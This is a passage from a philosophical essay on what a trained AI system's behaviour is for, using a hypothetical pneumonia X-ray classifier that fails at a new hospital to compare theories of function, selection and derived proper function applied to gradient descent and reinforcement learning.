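# What a trained AI system's behaviour is for, and when failure in new conditions is malfunction

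## What has to be judged, and the words needed to judge it

The function of a thing is what it is for, as opposed to everything it happens to do. For example, a corkscrew is for drawing corks and a heart is for pumping blood. Philosophers have long asked where functions come from, and the modern debate, which took shape in the 1970s, has mostly concerned organisms and ordinary tools. Trained AI systems fit awkwardly into that debate because their developers do not write down the behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, describes deep learning, the method behind today's general-purpose systems, as learning tasks from data instead of following hand-written instructions. When such a system does something strange, nobody can show that the behaviour is wrong by checking it against a line of code, so anyone who wants to know whether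 the system has broken must first settle what it was for.

### One failure, four verdicts

Suppose a company trains an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, on chest X-rays from one hospital. The company wants it to flag pneumonia. It is accurate on new X-rays from the same hospital, and the radiologists come to rely on it. Then a second hospital installs it, and within weeks the staff notice that it clears patients who have pneumonia and flags healthy ones.

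Those facts fit more than one kind of failure. The technician who copied the file may have damaged it, in which case a clean copy would work well on the second hospital's patients. That would be a malfunction, because something is wrong with the classifier itself. Or the copy may be identical to the one still working at the first hospital, but the second hospital's scanner produces darker images with less contrast. In that case the classifier is intact, and it fails because the conditions are unsuitable.

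Suppose instead that the supplier's instructions restrict the classifier to adults. If the second hospital has been running it on small children to save the radiologists' time, the hospital is misusing it. Now suppose a research team has been trying the classifier on tuberculosis, with the supplier's consent and a doctor also reading every image, and it does badly. This use is legitimate and nothing is damaged, but the use is new and nobody fitted the classifier for it.

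The verdicts can overlap, because malfunction and unsuitable conditions explain why an item failed, while misuse and legitimate new use describe how we judge what people did with it. For example, a hospital can misuse a damaged copy. Writers on AI policy tend to use "malfunction" more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and includes both unreliable operation and loss of control over a system under malfunctions. An undamaged classifier attached to the wrong scanner would probably fall under that heading as easily as a damaged one.

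A harder version of the story is close to real cases. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) recounts a finding by Zech and colleagues that a pneumonia model worked worse on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data, and cites other studies in which networks had learned hospital-specific markers instead of signs of disease. Suppose the first hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine that leaves a small mark in the corner of the image, and the classifier has learned to respond to the mark. The second hospital's machines leave no mark. The copy is undamaged, with every number as training left it. Whether this is a malfunction or a case of unsuitable conditions depends entirely on what the classifier's function is. If its function is what the company intended, it was defective from the start, but if its function is what training actually favoured,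 it is doing what it always did in a place where the mark is missing.

Good results at the first hospital would not have exposed the problem, because a classifier that relies on corner marks could score as well there as one that relies on the lungs. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) describes what researchers call underspecification, in which training can produce any of several solutions that perform identically on familiar data but fail in very different ways on unfamiliar data.

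### How a trained system comes to behave as it does

The classifier is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and training adjusts them. With the weights fixed, the network carries out a policy, which is a mapping from inputs to outputs or actions. The term comes from robotics and game-playing. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, and the term also applies to a classifier, which maps an X-ray to a label.

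In mathematics, any such mapping is a function, and *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) accordingly describes modern machine learning as "function approximation". This mathematical sense has no bearing on what a thing is for, since a damaged classifier still computes a function, though a different one from before.

To train the network, developers need a measure of how badly it is doing. The loss is a number that grows as the network's outputs depart from the right answers. If the network assigns probability *p* to pneumonia for an X-ray that a doctor has labelled "pneumonia", a common choice of loss is −log *p*, which is zero when the network is certain and climbs steeply as *p* approaches zero. Gradient descent then changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest. Each step follows the rule

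*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × (slope of the loss at *w*(old)),

where *w* stands for the weights and η for a small step size. Training repeats this step over many batches of examples. The effect, in the picture that *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* uses, is that the weights travel along the slope of an error landscape, which the paper compares to the fitness landscapes of evolutionary theory. The loss compares outputs with labels and nothing else. If a corner mark predicts the label, a step towards relying on the mark lowers the loss as surely as a step towards reading the lungs.

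Reinforcement learning replaces the answer sheet with a score. The system acts, and a reward, a single number, registers how well it is doing, without any indication of what the best action would have been. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the aim as choosing a policy π that maximises the expected sum of rewards,

V = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ],

where *s* is the state at each moment, *a* the action and *R* the reward. An action that earns little at once can still be the right one under this formula if it leads to states where rewards are high.

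Developers usually train large systems in stages. In pre-training, a network learns general abilities from a very large and varied body of text, images or sound. In fine-tuning, developers train the network further on a narrower body of material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general model trained further on radiological images. Developers often use reinforcement learning at this later stage. Small medical classifiers are trained in stages too; according to *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, they usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

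The trained network is also only one part of what a hospital buys. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) treats trained models as proper parts of AI systems, as an engine is part of a car. The image-handling software and the screen where the alert appears are other parts of the system, and they can fail when nothing is wrong with the network.

The last technical term is distribution shift, a difference between the data or situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. In medical imaging, for example, scanner settings, reconstruction protocols, staining procedures and patient populations vary from site to site (*MS-DKC*, 2026). One common form is covariate shift, in which the probability of the inputs, *p(x)*, changes while the probability of a label given an input, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution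 Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures that then has to work at night.

Calling something a "distribution shift" does not settle whether the system has malfunctioned, though engineers often talk as if it did. The causes that Hodge and colleagues list include a changed environment, such as heavier fog than anyone planned for, and bias in how the developers sampled their training data. They also include faults in the system's own equipment, such as a camera that has started to blur its images or a software module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. The statistics of the inputs could look much the same with fog as with a blurred camera, but in the fog an intact system has met unsuitable conditions, whereas with the blurred camera the network may be intact while the system around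 it malfunctions.

### Function, effect, goal and good

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Doctors use the noise for diagnosis, yet nobody thinks hearts are for thumping. *Function and Teleology* argues that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Manufacturers put wipers on a car because wipers clear water from the windscreen, and natural selection favoured hearts because they pumped blood, not because they thumped. A useful effect isn't necessarily a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) gives noses holding up glasses as a standard case of accidental utility that a theory of function ought to exclude.

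The hospital classifier flags pneumonia, warms the server room, shortens the radiologists' day and, in the version with the corner mark, sorts X-rays by the machine that took them. Even a complete list of such effects would not identify its function.

A function is also different from a goal. In *Teleology*, Tugby reserves goals for systems that act to bring about some end, and gives functions to things that contribute to such an end. In this sense, a thermostat arguably has a goal, while the metal strip inside it has the function of gauging temperature. A person's goal often differs from their function. For example, a night watchman's function is to guard a warehouse, but his own goal may be to pass the shift reading a novel.

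The word "goal" needs particular care in AI. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* says that the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent", so the designers supply the goal. *Subjective functions* (2025) contrasts goals of that kind, which are defined independently of the agent, with goals that an agent generates for itself. Neither usage settles what a system pursues after training. Reward shapes a policy, but the trained policy may pursue the reward, something that correlated with the reward during training, or nothing at all. Which of these is true is a question of fact about the particular system. The X-ray classifier almost certainly has no goals, but it can still have a function.

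Having a function does not make a thing good. Futility Closet's *Function Statements* (2014) describes a sewing machine with a self-destruct button. Pressing the button would never benefit anyone, but its function is plainly to destroy the machine. Similarly, a language model that a criminal trains to write convincing fraudulent emails functions properly when it deceives people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* makes the same point about the "norms" that come with biological functions. Defenders of these norms take them to be descriptive, so a statement of function does not imply anything about what ought to happen without a further premise. Some philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition do tie a thing's natural end to its good, and Tugby leaves the question open. For machines the descriptive reading seems safer, because it lets an investigator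 report both that a system works as designed and that nobody should have built it.

### Why a function has to leave room for failure

If a thing's function were whatever it does, nothing could fail. The classifier at the second hospital would be performing its function when it passed sick patients as clear. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, illustrates the point with a planet. A planet whose orbit drifts has not malfunctioned, because there was nothing it was supposed to do. A heart has a function, so it can malfunction by losing its rhythm. Without the possibility of failure, he argues, talk of function would add nothing to a description of the process.

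So it must be possible for a thing to have a function that it doesn't perform, or even can't perform. A knife in a drawer is for cutting, even if it never cuts anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mental content gives the example of a pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin. The gland still has the function of secreting it, which is why a doctor can call the gland defective.

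Not every inability counts as failure, though. The classifier does not detect broken ribs, but this is not a malfunction, because detecting them is not what it is for. Performance also comes in degrees. One heart pumps better than another, and a classifier can get slightly worse at a new site without anyone wanting to say that it has failed. Saying that a system is for finding pneumonia does not specify how many cases it may miss.

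Some philosophers deny that a theory of function must account for malfunction. One is Robert Cummins, whose 1975 work explains functions by what parts contribute to the capacities of a larger whole. On his approach, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on biology, a heart that has a hole in its septum and cannot circulate enough blood simply lacks the function of circulating it. This position is coherent, and it may suit a scientist who wants only to explain how a mechanism works. A hospital also needs to judge whether its classifier has failed. An engineer who followed Cummins could say exactly what the classifier does at each site, but she would need a standard from somewhere else to say that it had failed at its job.

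### Where a function could come from

That standard could come from several sources. One is the training history. On selected-effects theory, a thing's function is the past effect that explains why selection kept things of its kind, and gradient descent may be the right sort of process. Another source is the designers' purpose, which gives the classifier an intended function, in this case finding pneumonia. Users' intentions can also matter. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the function of a computer's trackpad may be what its designer or its user intended it to do. Finally, a part has a causal-role function because of what it contributes to the present organisation, whatever its history. If the second hospital's software moves every flagged X-ray to the top of the reading list, the classifier's role there is to order the queue.

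For an ordinary tool such as a corkscrew, these sources mostly imply the same function. In the version of the story with the corner mark, they imply different ones. The system's function is perhaps to respond to the mark if judged by its training history, to find pneumonia if judged by its designers' aims, and to order the queue if judged by the present arrangement. Barandiaran would set a limit on the last of these. He holds that an organism's functions arise from its own self-maintaining organisation, while an artefact's functions depend on an outside context of design, use and repair and disappear when that context is gone.

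An investigator therefore has to answer these questions in order. She first decides whether training gives behaviour a function at all and, if it does, which of the many effects present during training it selected. There may be more than one answer for a language model trained in several stages. If history, intention, use and present role point to different functions, she then decides whose standard applies. After that she can ask whether a failure lay in the item or in its surroundings, because "surroundings" means the conditions that explain how the item used to succeed, and success presupposes a function. If people had put the system to a new use, she also has to ask whether that use was legitimate, which again requires an established function that the new use departs from.

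### What hangs on the verdict

The right remedy depends on what went wrong. A damaged copy of the classifier should be restored from a good one. If the copy is sound but the scanner is different, restoring it achieves nothing, and the hospital can either have the company retrain the classifier on local images or restrict it to places where it works. Safety engineers formalise such restrictions as an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which they claim that a system is safe. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a Chinese road sign, which lies outside the domain of a car developed for Europe. Misuse also calls for restriction, this time of what people may do. A legitimate new use calls for relabelling, which means stating the new purpose openly and testing the system against it. When a model fails its tests before release, according to Hodge and colleagues, the developers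 must go back and either gather more data or redefine the requirements, two responses that imply very different things about what was wrong.

In the corner-mark case, a wrong verdict could lead the company to try repairs that don't work. Restoring the backup copy changes nothing, because it contains the same weights. Retraining on another year of X-rays from the first hospital would also fail, because those images carry the mark too. The company needs images that show the mark without the disease or the disease without the mark, and it won't look for them until someone concludes that the classifier never did what the company meant it to do.

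Responsibility also depends partly on the verdict. Damage in copying points to whoever installed the file, and use on small children points to the second hospital. Holding anyone to account also requires establishing who promised what and who could have known. Still, the wording of the verdict can affect who gets blamed. If the company can attribute the corner-mark failure to unsuitable conditions, the complaint becomes that the second hospital's X-rays lacked a mark the hospital had no reason to add.

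## Deciding whether training gives behaviour a function

The claim that training gave the X-ray classifier a function, whether finding pneumonia or responding to a corner mark, assumes that training can give things functions. Many processes shape things without giving them functions. The sea shapes a cliff, for example, but the cliff is not for anything. Philosophers who trace functions to history have mostly had natural selection in mind. Gradient descent shares some features of natural selection but not others, so whether training can give functions depends on which features the theory requires.

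### What selected-effects theory requires

Larry Wright developed the first full version of the theory in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mental content, he held that X has the function Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. For example, corkscrews draw corks, and people keep corkscrews because they draw corks. Wright wanted a formula that would cover both tools and organs without presupposing evolution. He and others pointed out that William Harvey discovered what the heart is for without knowing about natural selection.

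Wright's formula counts too many effects as functions. Christopher Boorse's counterexample was a leaking gas hose, where the leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who comes to mend it. The formula implies that the leak's function is to poison repairers. Wright later conceded a similar case, in which a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. He amended the formula to require that the consequence be a "virtue", which for natural selection means an adaptive effect. The formula also has trouble with malfunction, because its first part requires X to produce Z, and a heart that cannot pump doesn't produce circulation.

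Ruth Millikan's solution was to look only at the past. In the rough definition she gives in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989), an item has F as a proper function if it is a copy of earlier items that did F partly because of the features it copies, and if it exists because they did F. A diseased heart is therefore still for pumping, since its ancestors pumped. Wright denied that "X is there because it does Z" amounts to a claim about what things like X did in the past. Millikan objects that he never explains how something true now could cause something else to be true now.

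Her full definition comes from a book of 1984, and Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle*, work through it clause by clause. It starts with copying. B is a reproduction of A if the two share certain properties and natural laws make B's properties depend on A's, so that if A had been different, B would have differed accordingly. Items that descend from the same model by such copying form a family with a shared character, C. A member of the family has the proper function F if three conditions hold:

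1. Some of its ancestors performed F.
2. C correlated with F across a set of things that included those ancestors and also things without C, in part because C caused F in the ancestors.
3. That correlation helps to explain why the member exists.

The second condition involves a comparison. For example, hearts of a certain build spread because animals with them circulated blood better than animals without them.

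Karen Neander's 1991 definition, which she wrote for physiology and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in full, is narrower. Under it, a part of an organism has the function of doing what parts of the same type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind the part. Inclusive fitness is roughly an organism's success in passing on genes, including through relatives.

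Justin Garson instead loosened the theory, arguing that keeping some things and losing others can count as selection even if nothing reproduces. For example, a growing brain keeps some of its synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and loses others, partly because of what they do. Synapses have no offspring, so a surviving synapse is not a copy of anything and, by Millikan's main definition, has no function of its own. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, reports that in the version Garson published in 2019, partly with David Papineau, functions can come from either differential reproduction or differential retention within a population.

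The words "within a population" matter because hard pebbles outlast soft ones on a beach, and without some restriction their hardness would have the function of making them last. But hard pebbles don't survive at the expense of soft ones, so there is some reason to call a beach a collection of pebbles rather than a population.

### One set of weights moving downhill

Ordinary supervised training, which uses labelled examples, involves only one classifier, and each step of gradient descent shifts all its weights a little. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe the methods as making small changes to the weights and checking whether those changes would have improved the score. The check is hypothetical, because nobody builds the altered networks. Calculus gives the answer for every weight at once, and the training program then replaces the old values with new ones,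 so no variants of the classifier compete or reproduce.

The final weights easily satisfy Wright's original formula. They give right answers, and they are there because weights of that sort give right answers. But the gas leak satisfies the formula too, so satisfying it is only weak evidence of a function.

Neander's definition also excludes a trained classifier, which has no genotype and isn't part of an organism. But she was defining "function" as physiologists use it, and her definition excludes even corkscrews, which do have a function.

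Millikan's definition is harder to apply. One could treat the successive stages of the network as a family. If a weight is 0.40 at step 1,000, it will be close to 0.40 at step 1,001, and if it had been 0.50, it would have stayed close to 0.50. Each stage is therefore an approximate copy of the last. Mann and Pain similarly count the later stages of a system that keeps returning to the same states as reproductions of its earlier ones. They report that an anonymous reviewer thought this stretched Millikan's notion almost too far, and they concede the point.

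The comparison in Millikan's second condition is a bigger obstacle, because the set must include things that lack the character in question. In training, these could only be earlier stages of the same network or networks that nobody ever built. A slope is a fact about what would happen if the weights were different, whereas natural selection works on actual animals that lacked the trait and did worse.

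Still, the earlier stages did exist, and training changed them because of how they performed. If the network gives the correct label a probability *p*, and the loss is −log *p*, then training pushes up the network's raw score for that label with strength 1 − *p*. The push is 0.9 when the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.1, and 0.01 when that probability is 0.99. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) describes training as preserving combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifying those that have the wrong ones, which fits this arithmetic. Training retains weights depending on their effects, but it does so over time within one network instead of among many at once.

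A network's weights don't seem to form the kind of population Garson's theory requires. There are millions of them, much as there are many synapses in a brain, but gradient descent moves each weight according to its own slope and removes none, so no weight survives in place of another. Roloff thinks the hardest part of defending functions of Garson's kind is showing that the process acts on a delineated population, and I see no good way to show this for a network's weights without changing the example.

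Some developers, however, prune their networks by deleting connections that contribute little, which looks much more like what happens to synapses. Companies also often train several versions of a classifier, keep the one that does best on X-rays held back from training, and send copies to customers. The file at the second hospital is a copy in Millikan's plainest sense, and it exists because an earlier copy did well at the first. That file can have a proper function whether or not gradient descent gives functions to what it produces. The original cannot get a function this way, because it was not a copy of anything that had already done the job.

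The weights usually stay fixed after installation, so selection stops. Some philosophers tie function to recent selection to explain why a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying. For a fixed network, the most recent selection is the last stretch of training or the choice of which version to ship. Peter Schwartz suggested adding that traits that have stopped varying keep their function as long as they remain useful. If this rule were applied to each hospital separately, the classifier would lose its function wherever it stopped working, so it could no longer count as failing there.

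### A policy that tries things out

Reinforcement learning looks more like selection, because the system really does try different actions, and training strengthens those that earn more reward. The simplest case has two actions, A and B. The learner holds a score θ for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule:

p(a) = e^θ(a) / (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B)).

Its mean reward is J = p(A)r(A) + p(B)r(B). Raising the score for action *a* by a small amount raises p(a) at the rate p(a)(1 − p(a)) and lowers the other action's probability by the same amount. Multiplying each change by the reward for that action and adding up gives the gradient:

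∂J/∂θ(a) = p(a)(r(a) − J).

An action's score therefore rises if the action pays better than average and falls if it pays worse. Biologists use a very similar expression, the replicator rule, to follow a type's share of a population from one generation to the next:

new p(a) = p(a)(1 + r(a) − J),

where *r* now stands for reproductive success. The quantity p(a)(r(a) − J) appears in both. In the replicator rule it is the change in the share itself, while in the softmax learner it is the change in the score that lies behind the share.

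Suppose the learner starts with p(A) = 0.1, and that A earns a reward of 1 and B earns nothing. Then J = 0.1. The gradient is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for A and 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09 for B. With a learning rate of 1, the gap between the two scores grows by 0.18, and p(A) rises to about 11.7%. The replicator rule gives 0.1 × (1 + 1 − 0.1) = 0.19, or 19%. The difference between the two rules depends on how rare the better action is at the start:

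| Share of A before | After one softmax gradient step | After one replicator step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.2% | 75% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 19% |
| 1% | 1.02% | 1.99% |

In this example, a rare but successful type in a population nearly doubles, because each carrier reproduces at its own rate no matter how few there are. But rarity slows the softmax learner, because it seldom tries a rare action and because changing an action's score barely changes its probability when that probability is close to zero.

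These figures describe the average step, but a real learner samples one action at a time. In the common form of the method, it raises the score of the action it took by the reward times one minus that action's probability, and lowers the other score by the same amount. Nine times in ten it will try B, get no reward and leave the scores unchanged. When it tries A, it will get a reward of 1 and the two scores will move by +0.9 and −0.9, which takes p(A) from 10% to about 40%. Averaged over many tries, the change in A's score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which matches the gradient.

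Some other learning rules match the replicator rule exactly on average. One such rule takes a reward *r* between 0 and 1 and moves the probability of the action just taken a fraction *r* of the way to 1. In the same example, the learner has a one-in-ten chance of trying A, which raises p(A) to 1. Otherwise p(A) stays at 0.1. The average new p(A) is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

The likeness is close, since in both cases a type becomes more common because earlier instances of it really occurred and did better than the alternatives. Mann and Pain apply this view to a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. Its earlier presses are the ancestors of its present ones, and pressing "proliferates" by becoming more likely than the other things the rat might do. Garson also counts behaviour that an animal learns through reward as a product of selection. If they are right about the rat, it is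 hard to see why the two-action learner should be different.

But two processes can follow the same equation and still differ in important ways. The replicator rule describes how shares change, whether they are shares of a herd or the probabilities of one machine's next move. Nothing in the two-action learner reproduces. Its counterpart to copying is also selective in a way that biological copying isn't, because a sampled action becomes more probable only if it earns a reward, whereas an animal that breeds passes on its bad traits along with its good ones. Having a function also shouldn't depend on how closely the equations match. A softmax learner and one that follows the replicator rule on average could both end up choosing A nearly every time, and it would be strange to say that only one of them had acquired a function. The equations also don't identify which effect of A earned the reward,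 a question the next section addresses.

### Whether learning is enough

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) ask whether language models represent the world. Some theories of representation require a history of selection, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training supplies one, since it tends to retain weights that reduce error much as natural selection retains traits that increase fitness. They acknowledge a crucial difference, that mutations are random while training adjusts weights in the direction of lower loss, but consider it irrelevant because either process gives a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

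They seem right about randomness. If mutations had somehow been biased towards better hearts, hearts would still have spread because they pumped blood. But the lack of rivals is a separate difference, which they do not address. Their appeal to optimisation is also not enough, because a stream follows the slope of the land and settles in the lowest channel it can reach, yet the channel has no function. Training differs from the stream because its slope depends on how well the network's answers match the labels. So the argument should rest on feedback about effects, which does not require calling the process selection.

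Fred Dretske took roughly that view of animals. On Butlin's account of his theory, learning makes behaviour purposeful when three conditions hold. An internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of its surroundings, the system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. For example, a bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck when its visual system registers them. The visual state then has the function of indicating pellets, because its correlation with them is part of why the bird learned to peck in that state. In 1993 Dretske wrote that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because nothing artificial could also be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed learning in artificial networks.

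Nicholas Shea is more explicit that functions have several sources. Butlin describes Shea's account as disjunctive, meaning that it lists different ways of acquiring a function rather than looking for one definition that covers them all. The list includes natural selection and learning from feedback. Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that reliably bring about outcomes in varied circumstances. The gas leak is not on the list, and it lacks what Shea says the listed items have in common. Shea's explanation of what they share partly answers the objection that resorting to a list shows a theory has failed, though the objection has some force.

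Butlin extends this reasoning to machines. He lists five elements that natural selection and learning share: something whose features can persist or change, an environment, inputs from that environment, outputs that affect it, and feedback that determines which features persist. A feature's function is then whatever effect caused it to stabilise. The two-action learner has most of these elements in a very simple form. The X-ray classifier has them too, although during training its outputs do little more to the environment than prompt a correction.

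A strict selectionist will object that a feature can only be selected over rivals. To test this, imagine two companies with the same X-rays and the same starting network. One company uses gradient descent. The other makes a thousand copies of the network with small random changes, scores them, keeps the best and repeats the process. Suppose both end up with nearly the same weights. On the strict view, only the second company's training gave its classifier a function, so if both classifiers later failed in the same way, only the second could have malfunctioned by the standard of its training.

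The strict selectionist can accept that. Historical theories already allow things that are alike now to differ in function, and Millikan holds that the heart of an accidental duplicate of a person would not be for pumping blood. But the duplicate has no relevant history, whereas both classifiers have the weights they do because of how earlier weights performed on real X-rays. That seems to matter more than the presence of rivals, so I side with Shea and Butlin, although the resulting theory is less unified. Someone who insists on rivals could still allow the two-action learner a function, because its actions compete for probability.

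### Functions without goals

Butlin accepts that supervised and reinforcement learning both give a system functions, but argues that only reinforcement learning gives it goals. His example of supervised learning is AlexNet, a network that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It meets Dretske's conditions, because a pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas and training connected that pattern to the output "panda". Dretske's theory therefore implies that AlexNet is an agent, which Butlin takes to be a mistake in the theory.

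What AlexNet lacks, he says, is any sensitivity to the further consequences of its outputs. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training would take no notice if it did. He contrasts it with a system that learned to play Atari games by Q-learning. This method keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in state *s*, and after each move it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

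R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where *R* is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new state.

Suppose γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at zero, and each adjustment covers the whole difference. From the first state, one move earns 1 point and ends the game. Another earns nothing but leads to a second state, where a further move earns 10. After the learner has collected the 10 points once, its estimate for that last move is 10. The next time it makes the unrewarded first move, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Its estimate is now 9 for that move and at most 1 for the one-point move, so it will pass up the immediate point to get the 10 points later. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour, and it is what he means by having a goal.

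The two-action learner resembles a reproducing population quite closely, but on his account problems of that kind, called bandit problems, don't generally produce agents, because the learner's choice never changes the situation it faces next. So his line between agents and other systems doesn't follow how closely learning resembles natural selection. The learner's habit of choosing A can have a function even though the learner has no goal.

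History matters to Butlin as much as it does to Millikan. Engineers could record the moves of a skilled game-playing system and use supervised learning to train a second network to imitate them. The two systems might behave identically, but Butlin would call only the original an agent, because the imitator's training took no account of what its moves led to. He would also call a reinforcement learner an agent after engineers stopped its training and fixed its weights, because its past learning still explains what it does. This part of his argument is more contestable than the part about functions, since someone who thinks a system's goals depend on how it behaves now will not see why the imitator lacks them.

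### Functions that come from the producer

Under the second part of Millikan's theory, a trained policy could have a function even if gradient descent is nothing like selection, because a thing can get a function from whatever produced it. She calls this a derived proper function.

The standard example is the mechanism that rearranges the pigment in a chameleon's skin. We can assume, as Roloff does for the sake of the example, that the mechanism is for making the skin match whatever the animal is sitting on, rather than for making any particular colour. When a chameleon sits on a pattern that no chameleon has met before, the mechanism then has the function of producing that pattern. The pattern on the skin also has a function, to hide the chameleon from predators, although no earlier chameleon wore it.

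According to Roloff, a product has F₂ as a derived proper function if its producer has two proper functions, F₁ and F₂, achieves F₂ by first achieving F₁, and made the product in roughly the way that normally explains how it achieves F₁. For the chameleon, F₁ is matching the background and F₂ is hiding the animal. Because the producer must achieve F₂ through F₁, the product doesn't inherit a function that the producer merely performs alongside making it.

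The programs that carry out gradient descent fit this pattern. Developers have copied and reused them for years because the networks they produce behave as the training examples require. So a training program plausibly has a proper function of its own, of the same kind as the chameleon's. Its function is to produce a network that fits whatever examples it receives, and thereby to get new cases handled as the examples were. Cappelen and Dever similarly observe that the starting program for an imaginary credit-scoring system might, with different training data, have ended up judging people's political affiliation or their taste in films.

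If the training program is given X-rays that radiologists have labelled for pneumonia, the network it produces acquires the function of sorting new X-rays as the radiologists would. The program may also keep a log of its progress, but the network doesn't inherit the function of logging, because logging isn't a step towards sorting X-rays by way of the network. The network can have its function without descending from earlier networks or competing with others. Roloff makes this point about derived functions in general, since the rounds of selection that matter took place in the producer's past.

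This route also covers networks that never worked, which learning alone handles badly. Natural selection and learning can favour only effects that have actually occurred. If training goes wrong from the start and the network never learns to recognise pneumonia, it has no past success to give it that function. A derived function does not require past success, so the network can still be a failed pneumonia detector. Millikan gives the example of a can opener built on an entirely new principle, which is still a can opener even if it has never opened a can.

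Critics find the addition clumsy. Garson complains, in passages that Roloff quotes, that Millikan first denies functions to things that don't reproduce and then brings in a separate distinction to give them functions after all. Capraru argues that direct and derived functions rest on different grounds and so have no common definition. Roloff answers that a derived function only restates the producer's function for a particular situation. If the pigment mechanism is for matching backgrounds and this background is green, it follows that the mechanism should produce green and that the green should hide the animal. Roloff's answer seems right to me, and Garson himself concedes that derived functions can give functions to things that don't reproduce, though he finds the approach inelegant, which is his main objection.

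A more practical difficulty is deciding how specific the derived function is when the process that produces the behaviour goes wrong. Garson and Papineau raised the case of addictive drugs. Normally a rewarding experience releases dopamine, which strengthens the connections that led to the reward. Drugs such as nicotine release dopamine without the reward, so they strengthen the habit of taking the drug. Garson and Papineau say that the strengthened connections acquire the function of leading the person to seek the drug, and that Millikan's theory cannot explain this because the learning system was not working normally. Roloff replies that Millikan's theory never required normal production, only something that approximates it "in some undefined degree". Otherwise a false belief, which also comes from an abnormal process, would not count as a belief.

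The same thing can happen to a training program. Suppose a clerk reverses the labels in a file of patients, marking the sick as healthy and the healthy as sick. The program runs perfectly, and the network learns to clear people who have pneumonia. If the network's function comes only from what training favoured, it works well. If its function comes from the training program, the answer depends on what the program was supposed to fit the network to. If that was the file, the reversed answers are correct. But developers kept such programs because labels usually recorded the truth about the cases, and if the program was supposed to fit the network to the patients' real diagnoses, the network was defective from the start.

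## Finding which effect a training run selected

Any behaviour that training strengthens has several effects. If learning from feedback gives behaviour a function, as Shea and Butlin hold, then the function is the effect that led training to keep the behaviour, and an investigator has to identify that effect. This is easy if the effects sometimes occurred separately during training, because she can see which of them was rewarded. But sometimes two effects always occurred together. Finding pneumonia and finding the corner mark would have done so if every pneumonia patient's X-ray at the first hospital had the mark and no other X-ray did.

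### The frog and the fly

Philosophers usually discuss this problem using a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. We can assume for simplicity that all such things in its natural habitat are flies. Jerry Fodor used the example against theories on which the content of a mental state depends on functions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mental content presents his argument, if snapping at flies helped the frog, then snapping at small, dark, moving things helped it equally, because they were the same things. The frog's history therefore gives us no reason to prefer either description of what its detector is for. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet rolled past it, the detector is in error if it is for detecting flies, but not if it is for detecting small, dark, moving things.

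Most replies start from Elliott Sober's 1984 distinction between selection *of* a thing and selection *for* a property. He illustrates it with a toy in which balls of several sizes drop through layers of holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these all happen to be green. There is selection of green balls, but selection for smallness, because colour made no difference to which balls got through. Likewise, hearts were selected for pumping blood, not for the thumping sound they make. Two effects can therefore always occur together even though only one of them caused the selection.

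The frog is a harder case than the heart, because the heart's thumping contributed nothing to survival, whereas the frog got food by detecting small, dark, moving things. In Neander's example, a gene changed the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, which increased its oxygen uptake. This let the antelope reach higher ground and richer pasture, which improved its nutrition and its chances of reproducing. Selection favoured the gene for every step in that chain. We can use Sober's distinction to rule out by-products, but not to decide between a means and the end it serves.

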